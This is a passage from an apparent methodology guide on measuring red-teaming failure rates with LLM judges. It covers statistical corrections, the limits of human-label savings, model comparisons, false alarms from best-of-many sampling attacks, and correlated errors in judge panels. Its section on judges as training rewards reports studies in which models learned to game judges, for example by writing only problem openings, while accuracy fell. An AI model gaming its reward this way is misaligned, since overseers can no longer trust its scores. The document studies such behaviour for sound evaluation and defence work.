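Suppose people find 12 failures in 1,000 outputs, a rate of 1.2 percent. The judge flags 6.6 percent of the same outputs and 5.85 percent of 100,000 others. The labelled sample apparently has a slightly higher failure rate than the other outputs, so 1.2 percent is probably a little high. With λ = 0.15, the corrected estimate is 1.2 + 0.15 × (5.85 − 6.6), or about 1.09 percent.

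Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original version of PPI. The estimate is right on average in both cases, because the difference in brackets averages zero, but λ changes its precision. The best λ is approximately the covariance of the human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts, both of which the team can estimate from its data. In the example, it is about 0.15. This narrows the margin from ±0.62 points to ±0.58, whereas a λ of 1 would widen it to ±1.4 by adding much of the judge's noise to a fairly good human estimate.

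Because λ adapts to the judge, PPI++ is essentially never less precise than human labels alone, apart from some risk in small samples. How much it helps depends on the failure rate. For the same judge and a true failure rate of 50 percent, PPI++ would make 1,000 human labels as informative as about 3,600.

PPI++ requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the kind of output the team wants to measure. Suppose a team reuses labels from an old model that fails 5 percent of the time to test a new one that fails 1 percent of the time. Even with λ = 1, PPI would give 1.6 percent on average, and smaller values of λ would keep the estimate closer to the old model's 5 percent. The Rogan-Gladen estimator would give the correct 1 percent, but only if the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on both models. Lee and colleagues prefer it because teams often collect calibration labels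 once and then reuse them.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another method, a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate that uses the judge's true and false positive rates. One version treats different kinds of output separately, for judges whose accuracy varies between them.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such method can achieve. They assume that the human and judge verdicts are both yes-or-no, that the team labels outputs at random, and that the estimator is unbiased. It also has to treat the judge as a black box, without modelling how verdicts depend on the particular prompt. Under these conditions no estimator is more precise than PPI with the best λ, and the judge multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

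1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones.

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the target model is correct. The judge can then at most double the effective number of human labels, however many outputs it grades. They had leading models in mind, which may be better at a task than the model judging them.

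In a safety test, "getting things right" means not failing, so a target that fails 1 percent of the time gets things right 99 percent of the time. The judge in the example is right about only 94.95 percent of outputs, so the limit applies even if the judge is the more capable model. The limit applies unless the judge is wrong less often than the target fails. The table shows what this requires when the true failure rate is 1 percent and the sensitivity is 90 percent.

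| Specificity | Outputs the judge gets wrong | 1,000 human labels are worth at most |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 5.1% | 1,150 |
| 99% | 1.1% | 1,730 |
| 99.5% | 0.6% | 2,360 |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 5,240 |

For rare failures, then, a team gains much more by reducing false alarms than by running the judge on more outputs.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that the judge reduces the number of labels needed, either. If the target fails 1 percent of the time and the judge flags 1 percent of outputs at random, the judge's verdicts match the correct labels on 98 percent of outputs and the raw rate is exactly right. But the verdicts contain no information about which outputs are failures, so the team needs as many labels as it would without the judge. The raw rate would be wrong for a model with a different failure rate, and the team couldn't tell that from the agreement figure.

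In experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues had strong models judge other models' answers on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. The best possible savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 was the judge on MT-Bench, the savings came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Using probability scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings slightly.

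A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the target raises the limit. The maximum gain is two divided by the ratio of the judge's mistakes to the target's, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes allows a gain of up to a factor of four. Such a judge is most likely when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a team has enough data to train a specialised judge.

The theorem also assumes that people label outputs at random, and a team can sample more cleverly. Suppose people read all 585 outputs that the judge flagged in the example and confirm 90 failures. They then read a random 415 of the 9,415 outputs it passed, and most likely find no failures there. At 95 percent confidence, the judge missed no more than about 68, so the true rate is between 0.9 and 1.6 percent. A random sample of 1,000 with 10 failures would give a range of about 0.5 to 1.8 percent for the same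 amount of reading. (Dorner and colleagues found that once a team samples in groups like this, PPI rarely more than doubles the value of the labels at the frontier.)

### Comparing two models

Correcting one rate is easier than comparing two, because a judge's error rates can differ between models. In the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge that is 80 percent accurate on two equally unsafe models produces measured rates of 46 and 60 percent. Those figures imply the following error rates.

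| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Youden's J | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with model A's error rates | 50% | 73% |

If the team measures the judge's error rates separately for each model, the correction removes the false difference. If it measures them only on model A and uses those error rates to correct both models' results, the gap grows from 14 points to 23.

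Judge errors can also bias comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that common judges mistake some confused, invented replies for real failures. An attack that uses meaningless text to confuse the target may produce more of these replies, and so look more effective than it is.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested shared corrections on real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two larger models served as judges. Each read a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler checked every estimate against the answer key. Here the judges flag correct answers instead of failures, but the equations are the same.

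For the shared correction, he measured each judge's errors only on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores, as a team might do when it has labels for its current model but none for a new one. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in biology, in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---:|---:|
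| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Gemma was better than Qwen, but the raw verdicts ranked it below Qwen, and the shared correction put it far behind, with intervals entirely below zero. The correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. Mistral Large accepted 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6 percent of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma, so it barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to each model separately gave intervals too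 wide to use. PPI++ got the direction right but made the difference about three times too large.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting any corrected comparison. This check clearly flagged the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The two models were almost tied in mathematics, with a true difference of +0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ estimated the difference at −0.9 and −0.8 points, with intervals that included the true value.

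The difference in J can also miss a problem entirely. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, J is 0.6 for both models, so the difference is zero, but the shared correction is off by 23 points. A team therefore has to compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Fiedler's formula shows which of them matters more. If a team measures the judge's errors on an old model and applies them to a new one, the error in the new model's corrected rate is

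[θ × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × difference in specificity] / J

where θ is the new model's true rate, J comes from the old model, and each difference is the new model's value minus the old one's. When failures are rare, θ is small and the difference in specificity dominates. Suppose both models fail 1 percent of the time, but the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of the old model's harmless outputs and 7 percent of the new one's. The corrected rate for the new model would be 3.3 percent, so it would look more than three times as dangerous. Detecting a gap of 2 points in the false positive rate takes a couple of thousand labelled harmless outputs from each model, which removes most of the savings from sharing labels.

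A raw comparison can also be right by luck. When Mistral Large judged answers to law questions, its raw verdicts gave the two models accuracies of 72 and 70 percent, but the true figures were 33 and 31. The judge overestimated both models by almost the same amount, so the measured difference between them was nearly correct. A team that checked only this difference would have wrongly concluded that the judge was excellent.

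### Choosing a method

A team can choose among the raw rate, a correction and more human labels in this order:

1. **Check whether the raw rate is enough.** The true rate can't exceed the measured rate divided by the sensitivity, which is 6.5 percent in the example. If the team only has to show that fewer than 10 percent of attempts succeed, it can stop there, provided it has labelled enough failures to be sure of the sensitivity. The raw rate may also do for a comparison if the gap is much larger than any plausible difference in the judge's errors.
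2. **Otherwise, label a random sample from each target model and count the failures.** If the margin of error is small enough for the decision, the team should report this count.
3. **If the margin is too wide, apply PPI++ to the same labels.** The team can estimate ρ from the labelled sample and calculate the largest possible gain before paying for more judge runs.
4. **If the gain is too small, collect more human labels or improve the judge.** For rare failures, people should read everything the judge flags, if they can, and a random sample of what it passes.
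5. **Use a Rogan-Gladen correction with older labels only when fresh ones are unavailable.** Sensitivity and specificity have to carry over to the new model, J has to be well above zero, and the interval has to be narrow enough to use. If two models are close, the team shouldn't rank them this way.

The team should choose its correction method before it sees the results, because by picking among the five methods in Fiedler's biology test it could have reported almost any difference it wanted. Along with the final rate, it should publish the raw rate, the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model with their intervals, the number of labels it used, and which model's outputs they came from.

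## What happens when the judge also guides the search

The corrections in the previous section assume that the judge only grades outputs and does not influence which ones the pipeline produces or keeps. Many pipelines also use the judge to pick the best of several attempts, to give the attacker feedback on how close it came, or to reward a model during training, and its mistakes then do more damage.

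| Use of the judge | Effect of one false alarm |
|---|---|
| Grading finished outputs | One wrong verdict among many |
| Picking the best of many attempts | The whole goal counts as a failure |
| Steering the attacker | The attacker makes more outputs of the kind the judge misreads |
| Rewarding a model in training | The model may learn to write such outputs itself |

### How selection collects false alarms

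Suppose a target model never fails, and the judge wrongly flags only one harmless reply in 1,000. If the pipeline grades one reply for each of 100 goals, it will probably report no failures at all. But suppose it collects 392 replies per goal and counts the goal as met when the judge flags any of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false report for each goal is

1 − 0.999^392 = 0.32

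so the pipeline reports an ASR of about 32 percent for a harmless model. To keep that figure below 5 percent, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one reply in 7,600. Showing that a judge is this accurate would take about 23,000 labelled harmless replies without a single false alarm.

Most models fail sometimes. Suppose the model fails in 5 percent of tries on 10 of the 100 goals and never fails on the other 90. The judge catches 90 percent of real failures and still wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000.

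| | ASR with a perfect judge | ASR with this judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| One try per goal | 0.5% | 0.55% |
| Any of 392 tries | 10% | 39% |

The rise from 0.5 to 10 percent occurs because the second figure measures whether the model ever fails in 392 tries, instead of how often it fails in one. The rise from 10 to 39 percent is judge error. Real failures can occur on only 10 goals, but false alarms keep accumulating on the other 90 as the number of tries grows. As a result, the share of reported failures that are false rises from about one in six with one try to three quarters with 392.

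The same thing happens with judges that give scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. A search that keeps the highest-scoring outputs therefore favours those that got a lucky grade or that suit the judge's biases.

The 32 percent figure depends on the errors being independent and equally likely for every goal, but a judge that misreads one reply to a request will probably misread similar replies to the same request. Suppose it wrongly flags 10 percent of the replies to one goal in every hundred, and none of the replies to the others. The average false positive rate is still 0.1 percent, but the pipeline now falsely reports only 1 percent of goals, and more tries won't raise that. Each affected goal gets about 39 flags, which looks like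 strong evidence of a real weakness. To estimate how many goals a pipeline reports falsely, a team therefore needs to know how the errors are spread across goals as well as their average rate.

### One attempt or the best of many

The figure of 392 comes from a study by Yangsibo Huang and others that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. Huang's team reported an ASR of 89 percent for its own attack on Llama 2 and 31 percent for a rival attack. The team collected 392 replies per goal for its own attack and used a scoring model to pick the best one, but collected only one reply per goal for the rival. It could have made the comparison fairer by trying 392 of the 500 candidate prompts that the rival method generates as it runs.

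Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same 100 requests, collecting 49 replies to each request at each of the model's sampling settings. For the larger of the two chat models they tested, the success rate of a single reply stayed near 20 percent at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature. A higher temperature made the model less likely to comply with many requests but gave a small chance of success to others that had had almost none. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average success rate, but over many replies the small chances added up, so more requests succeeded at least once.

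Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a baseline with no attack. They sent each of the 160 prompts published by Chu and colleagues to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a high temperature. The judge marked at least one response as a success for 83 percent of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had reported 31 percent for a single try, and 88 percent for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 tries each. Most of the other methods scored below 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, if an elaborate attack does no better than repetition, its results don't show that it adds anything. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any new method judged by its best result from many tries be required to beat this baseline.

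This part of the paper's argument assumes a perfect judge, and the ASR still rises because the question has changed. But the experiments used a real classifier, and the paper doesn't estimate how much of the 83 percent is false alarms. Many of the 160 prompts were also harmless to begin with. To separate these effects, someone would have to read flagged replies for each of the 133 or so prompts that the judge counted as successes.

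### False alarms in sampling attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* includes human labels for this kind of output. Some of the attacks tested use no feedback from a judge, one keeps sampling until a judge flags something, and another uses the judge's scores to improve its next attempt. The sampling attack made up to 10,000 tries per request. If the judge's errors were independent, a false positive rate of just 0.1 percent would make a false report almost certain over 10,000 tries.

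The researchers corrected each attack's ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people confirmed as harmful. In the paper's opening example, the sampling attack had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. A team that relied on the judge would have concluded that the sampling attack was the most dangerous.

This correction is crude because it treats every goal as if it depended on a single flagged output. People confirmed about 22 percent of all labelled outputs as harmful. At that precision, one flag has a 22 percent chance of being a real failure, but ten independent flags would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

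Requiring several flags per goal helps less when errors repeat on the same goals. In the example of the model that never fails, requiring three flags would cut false reports from 32 percent of goals to under 1 percent if the errors were independent, but would remove none of the false reports if the errors all fell on one goal in a hundred. The paper found signs of repeated errors on several requests, where the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A three-flag rule also misses real failures that occur rarely.

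The researchers also checked whether outputs became more harmful as an attack went on. Human ratings stayed roughly flat, and the paper suggests that attacks may be optimising for quirks of the judge. People rated only outputs that a judge had already flagged, so the ratings show that outputs flagged late were no more harmful than those flagged early, but not whether the attacks produced harmful outputs more often over time.

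### When the judge supplies the reward

Developers often train the next version of a model on the failures that a pipeline finds. In the example with 100 goals, 29 of the 39 reported failures are false, so most of the training examples would teach the model to avoid harmless replies. The same judge would then flag fewer replies, which would make the model appear safer. If the judge's verdicts serve directly as the reward, the model can learn to score well with the judge without getting better at the task.

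The best evidence for this comes from mathematics, because the judge's decisions can be checked against an answer key. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without a key, and train on its preferences. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 percent of answers to new problems, up from 72 percent, but only 20 percent were correct, about the same as before. When Zhou used the same data and training method but rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate barely changed and accuracy rose by 3 points. The rise in acceptance therefore probably came from rewarding the judge's preferences rather than from training itself.

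Zhou made the problem easy to see by having the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. When the model was allowed to reason, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy fell from 74 points to between 9 and 13. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because those are the only ones the judge can wrongly accept. Similarly, an attacker trained on a judge's verdicts has the most opportunities to exploit false alarms when the target is very safe, because nearly every output is harmless and could be wrongly flagged.

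Better judges are harder to exploit. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on similar problems against several judges. The table shows results for the smaller model on 200 problems it hadn't trained on.

| Judge used as the reward | Judge accepts, before → after | Correct, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
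| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

With the two weakest judges, a team that looked only at the judge's verdicts would have seen a perfect score while the model lost most of its ability. Rewarding correct answers left this model's accuracy at 32 percent, so the judges caused the steep falls, but the strongest judge may not have caused the lack of improvement under it. Rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge raised either model's average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage.

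The judging mistakes that training exploits can range from ordinary to absurd. The strongest judge accepted an answer that worked out every earlier step of a word problem correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. In a training run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the model stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge kept rewarding these, even though it was given the reference answer.

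Validating the judge before training doesn't show how often it will be wrong once training begins. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. On medical answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger judges on 83 percent of criteria. The panel also checked criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as satisfied since the previous training checkpoint. It unanimously rejected 39 percent of these early in training and 65 percent by the end. With a stronger training judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

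A judge's false rejections can also spread to questions outside the training set. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". For one model, the 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that it answered correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98 percent of the other former capitals it had known, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia, although none of these questions had appeared in training. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it got 94 percent of the refused capitals right. In a separate test, changing only the 12 verdicts raised the refusal rate for such capitals from 5 to 90 percent. Overall accuracy and refusal rates looked normal.

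A safety judge that often flags harmless questions about medicines, for example, could in principle teach a model to refuse the whole subject. Yue and Vance tried one refusal task, but the judges' mistakes there didn't cluster by category, so the experiment couldn't test this. They also found that wrongly rewarded answers mostly affected the questions the model had trained on, which seems to conflict with Zhou's and Wang's results. Answer length may explain the difference. Answers of a few words leave little room for a persuasive style, and Yue and Vance did find that a judge's preference for longer answers carried over to new questions.

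### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is to use a separate judge for the final grade. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a stronger grader only for evaluation. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) re-scores answers with judges from two other model families, because the score used in training is bound to rise.

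A second judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's. In the example of the model that never fails, the first judge's selection produces a false alarm for 32 percent of goals. If a second judge then grades the one selected reply for each of these goals and wrongly flags one in 1,000, the final false-alarm rate is about 0.03 percent. If it wrongly flags half of them, the rate is 16 percent, and if it wrongly flags all of them, the rate is still 32 percent. The second judge's accuracy on ordinary replies doesn't show how often it will wrongly flag the selected ones, so the team has to measure its accuracy on those.

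In Zhou's results, a Llama judge accepted 48 percent of the model's wrong answers before training and 57 percent after, and a Gemma judge went from 76 to 92 percent, although neither judge had taken part in the training. Using a panel of judges as the reward didn't help, because the model learned to satisfy the whole panel. A team that uses its "separate" judge to choose between versions of a model has likewise made that judge part of the search, so the team needs another judge for the final grade.

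Changing how the judge reached its verdict did work. A judge that Zhou told to recompute the answer and check it still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2 percent. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem, and in a programming test it made the weakest judge worse. It also requires an answer that the judge can compare with its own, which few red-teaming requests have.

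A separate judge with the same criteria will also miss anything the criteria leave out. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical consultations raised the score for covering the required content by 5 points, while the score for appropriateness, which wasn't part of the reward, fell by 28. The same judge gave both scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they didn't. The final evaluation therefore needs some criteria that weren't used in training.

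*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect the problem during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another family both grade new answers. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's falls, the model is probably learning to raise the first score without improving its answers. According to the paper, a fixed bias in either judge can't cause this divergence, because it would shift that judge's whole curve by the same amount. A bias that depends on style could cause it, though, if the model's style changes during training.

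Fresh samples remove the bias that comes from selecting lucky results. Suppose a team reruns an attack 100 times after it produced one flagged reply. If the flag was a one-in-1,000 accident, the chance of seeing another is about 10 percent. If ten more appear, the result is repeatable, but the judge may be making the same mistake each time. If none appear, the original reply may still be a real failure, since a rare one may not recur in 100 tries. After training, fresh samples should come from new requests, because the model may have memorised replies that satisfied the judge on the old ones.

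Only a check against the criterion itself can distinguish a repeated mistake from a real failure, and for most red-teaming that means a person reading the reply. Selection keeps the reading manageable. In the example with 100 goals, the pipeline collects 39,200 replies, but people can start with 39, one for each reported goal. If that reply is harmless, they should read the goal's other flagged replies too. They would confirm about 10 goals, which is a minimum because it leaves out failures the judge missed. As in validation, the readers shouldn't know the judge's verdicts, so the team should mix in some unflagged replies. Even so, persuasive outputs can mislead people too. Zhou cites earlier work in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their human evaluators.

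A fixed attempt budget makes comparisons fairer by giving every model and attack the same number of attempts. The team should set the number in advance, make every attempt even after the first flag, and report the rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts and at the end. But the judge's error rate can still differ between models. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of one harmless model's replies and 0.2 percent of another's, the two would look almost identical after one attempt, but their reported rates would be 32 and 54 percent after 392 independent attempts each.

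## Adding further judges and human reviewers

A team that doesn't trust a single judge can add more judges and take a majority vote, or have people check the verdicts. As with using a separate judge for the final grade, either step helps only if the added judges or reviewers make mistakes on different outputs from the original judge.

### What a majority vote can add

Suppose three judges are each right about 90 percent of outputs, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

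0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

If three judges each err on 10 percent of outputs and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8 percent. If all three err on the same outputs, the error rate stays at 10 percent.

Most real panels fall in between. The error correlation between two judges is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they err on exactly the same outputs. Suppose the three judges sometimes all give the same verdict for the same reason and otherwise decide independently. If the correlation is 0.56, the majority is right about 93 percent of the time, so more than half of the possible gain is lost.

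A majority vote can be less accurate than the average judge. Suppose three judges each assess the same 100 outputs. All three are right about 70 of them, and exactly two are wrong about each of the other 30. The judges make 60 errors in 300 verdicts, so their average accuracy is 80 percent, but the majority is right only 70 percent of the time.

### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 42 percent in the larger group, where random choice would give about 13 percent, and 60 percent in the smaller group, where it would give 33 percent. Models from the same company shared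 more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models. They also had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. As a judge, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71 percent of answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version and Llama 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy, and this bias extended beyond a judge's own model family. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent assessment.

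Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested what this does to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 29 of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. (Kohli identified the best judge from the same items, which flatters it slightly.)

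Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is their average error correlation. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2. However many judges a team adds at that correlation, it can't get more than 1/r, or about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer judges on choosing the better of two replies. The table shows the results for a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The last row is calculated from the average accuracy.

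| | General replies (400 pairs) | Safety replies (300 pairs) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average accuracy of one judge | 92% | 71% |
| Average error correlation | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Majority accuracy if errors were independent | 98% | 80% |

On the safety replies, the majority vote scored three points lower than the average judge. With 300 pairs, that difference could be chance, but the majority also scored 12 points lower than it would have if the judges had voted independently, and that difference is too large to be chance.

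Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is counted as mistaken, so the judges seem to share an error. Suppose 4 percent of labels are wrong, and two judges are each truly right 96 percent of the time with independent errors. Both would appear about 92 percent accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46. The effect grows as judges become more accurate, because wrong labels then account for more of their apparent errors. It could therefore also explain part of the trend that Kim and Goel found. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10 percent of the labels at random and saw little effect, but their judges were weaker and made many errors of their own. Kohli's labels are less open to this objection because each is based on 100 people.

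Adding a different kind of judge gives more independent information, but not necessarily better verdicts. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes on general replies from 1.9 to 3.8. But because the small judges were often wrong, the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, still below the three-judge panel's 93.3 percent.

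Counting correlated votes as separate observations also makes results look too certain. For one category of replies, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs, with ten votes on each pair. A test that treated the 1,000 votes in each set as independent found a significant difference in 79 percent of the sets, compared with 52 percent for a test that counted each pair once.

### AgentRedBench's second judge

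*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) describes a red-teaming benchmark for agents that use workplace software such as email and calendars. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both attacker and judge, so the researchers checked its verdicts by having GPT-5.4 regrade the stored transcripts of 178 attempts in which Haiku was also the target.

| | GPT-5.4: attack succeeded | GPT-5.4: partly succeeded | GPT-5.4: did not succeed | Total |
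|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku: attack succeeded | 60 | 3 | 2 | 65 |
| Haiku: partly succeeded | 2 | 24 | 1 | 27 |
| Haiku: did not succeed | 0 | 11 | 75 | 86 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 78 | 178 |

When partial successes count as harm, as they do in the benchmark, the judges agreed on 164 of the 178 attempts (92.1 percent), with a kappa of 0.84. Haiku reported harm in 92 attempts (51.7 percent) and GPT-5.4 in 100 (56.2 percent). Of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 alone reported harm in 11 and Haiku alone in 3. If each judge were equally likely to be the one reporting harm when they disagreed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time, so there is some evidence that GPT-5.4 was the stricter judge.

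GPT-5.4 reported a partial success in all 11 cases. If only full successes counted, Haiku's rate would be higher, at 36.5 percent against 34.8. The judges seem to differ mainly on where partial success begins. A third judge would only add another interpretation of that threshold, but a clearer criterion could settle it.

Dingeto and Leeney conclude that using Haiku as its own judge didn't inflate the reported rate. The check shows that Haiku was no more likely to report harm than GPT-5.4, but it can't show that either judge was right. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so the 14 disagreements mean at least 14 errors in 356 verdicts, or 3.9 percent. The true error rate could be higher, because the judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. If both had misread 20 of the other transcripts in the same way, kappa would still be 0.84.

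A second judge also has to grade without seeing the first one's verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence.

### Failures that the judge never flags

People seem less likely than a second model to make the same errors as the first. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe agent actions and deceptive replies. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and a model, and at 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Groups of three people were right about as often as Sonnet (62.5 and 65.3 percent), and on 12.7 percent of all items the group was right and Sonnet was wrong. The researchers chose tasks that are hard for models, so people may add less on easier ones.

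Knowing when to prefer the human answer is harder. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and raters. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than with the better source alone.

Reviewers also can't correct a verdict they never see. Suppose a pipeline produces 10,000 outputs, the judge flags 200, and people read all 200 and confirm 120 failures. The team knows that 60 percent of the flags are right, but not how many failures the judge missed among the other 9,800 outputs. If people read a random 300 of those and find 3 failures, the 1 percent rate implies about 98 missed failures in all. The estimated total is then 218, and the judge's estimated sensitivity is 120/218, or 55 percent. A team that read only the flagged outputs would have reported a failure rate of 1.2 percent instead of 2.2 percent.

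Three failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent interval runs from about 20 to 283 missed failures, so the sensitivity could be from 30 to 86 percent. Reading 3,000 unflagged outputs and finding 30 failures would narrow the sensitivity range to between 46 and 64 percent. Readers who wrongly reported 1 percent of harmless outputs as failures would also report about 3 in 300 even if there were none, so a second person should check the apparent failures blind, as in validation.

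A random sample can contain no failures even when the full set of outputs has some. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* random outputs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 3/*n*. Dingeto and Leeney apply this rule to a filter that raised no false alarms on 110 harmless items, so its false positive rate could be as high as 2.7 percent. In the example above, finding no failures in 300 unflagged outputs would give an upper limit of 1 percent, or 98 missed failures, so the sensitivity could still be as low as 55 percent. To show that it was at least 90 percent, reviewers would have to read about 2,200 unflagged outputs and find no failures.

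*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) shows why both kinds of reading are necessary. Its judge decided whether reported software flaws matched known ones. The researchers checked every match the judge had accepted and found only one mistake. Two security researchers also labelled 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 48. The other two were real matches that the judge had rejected, which checking only the accepted matches could not have revealed.

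### Reviewers who defer to the judge

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: overlooking problems that a system fails to flag and acting on its wrong advice. It adds that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

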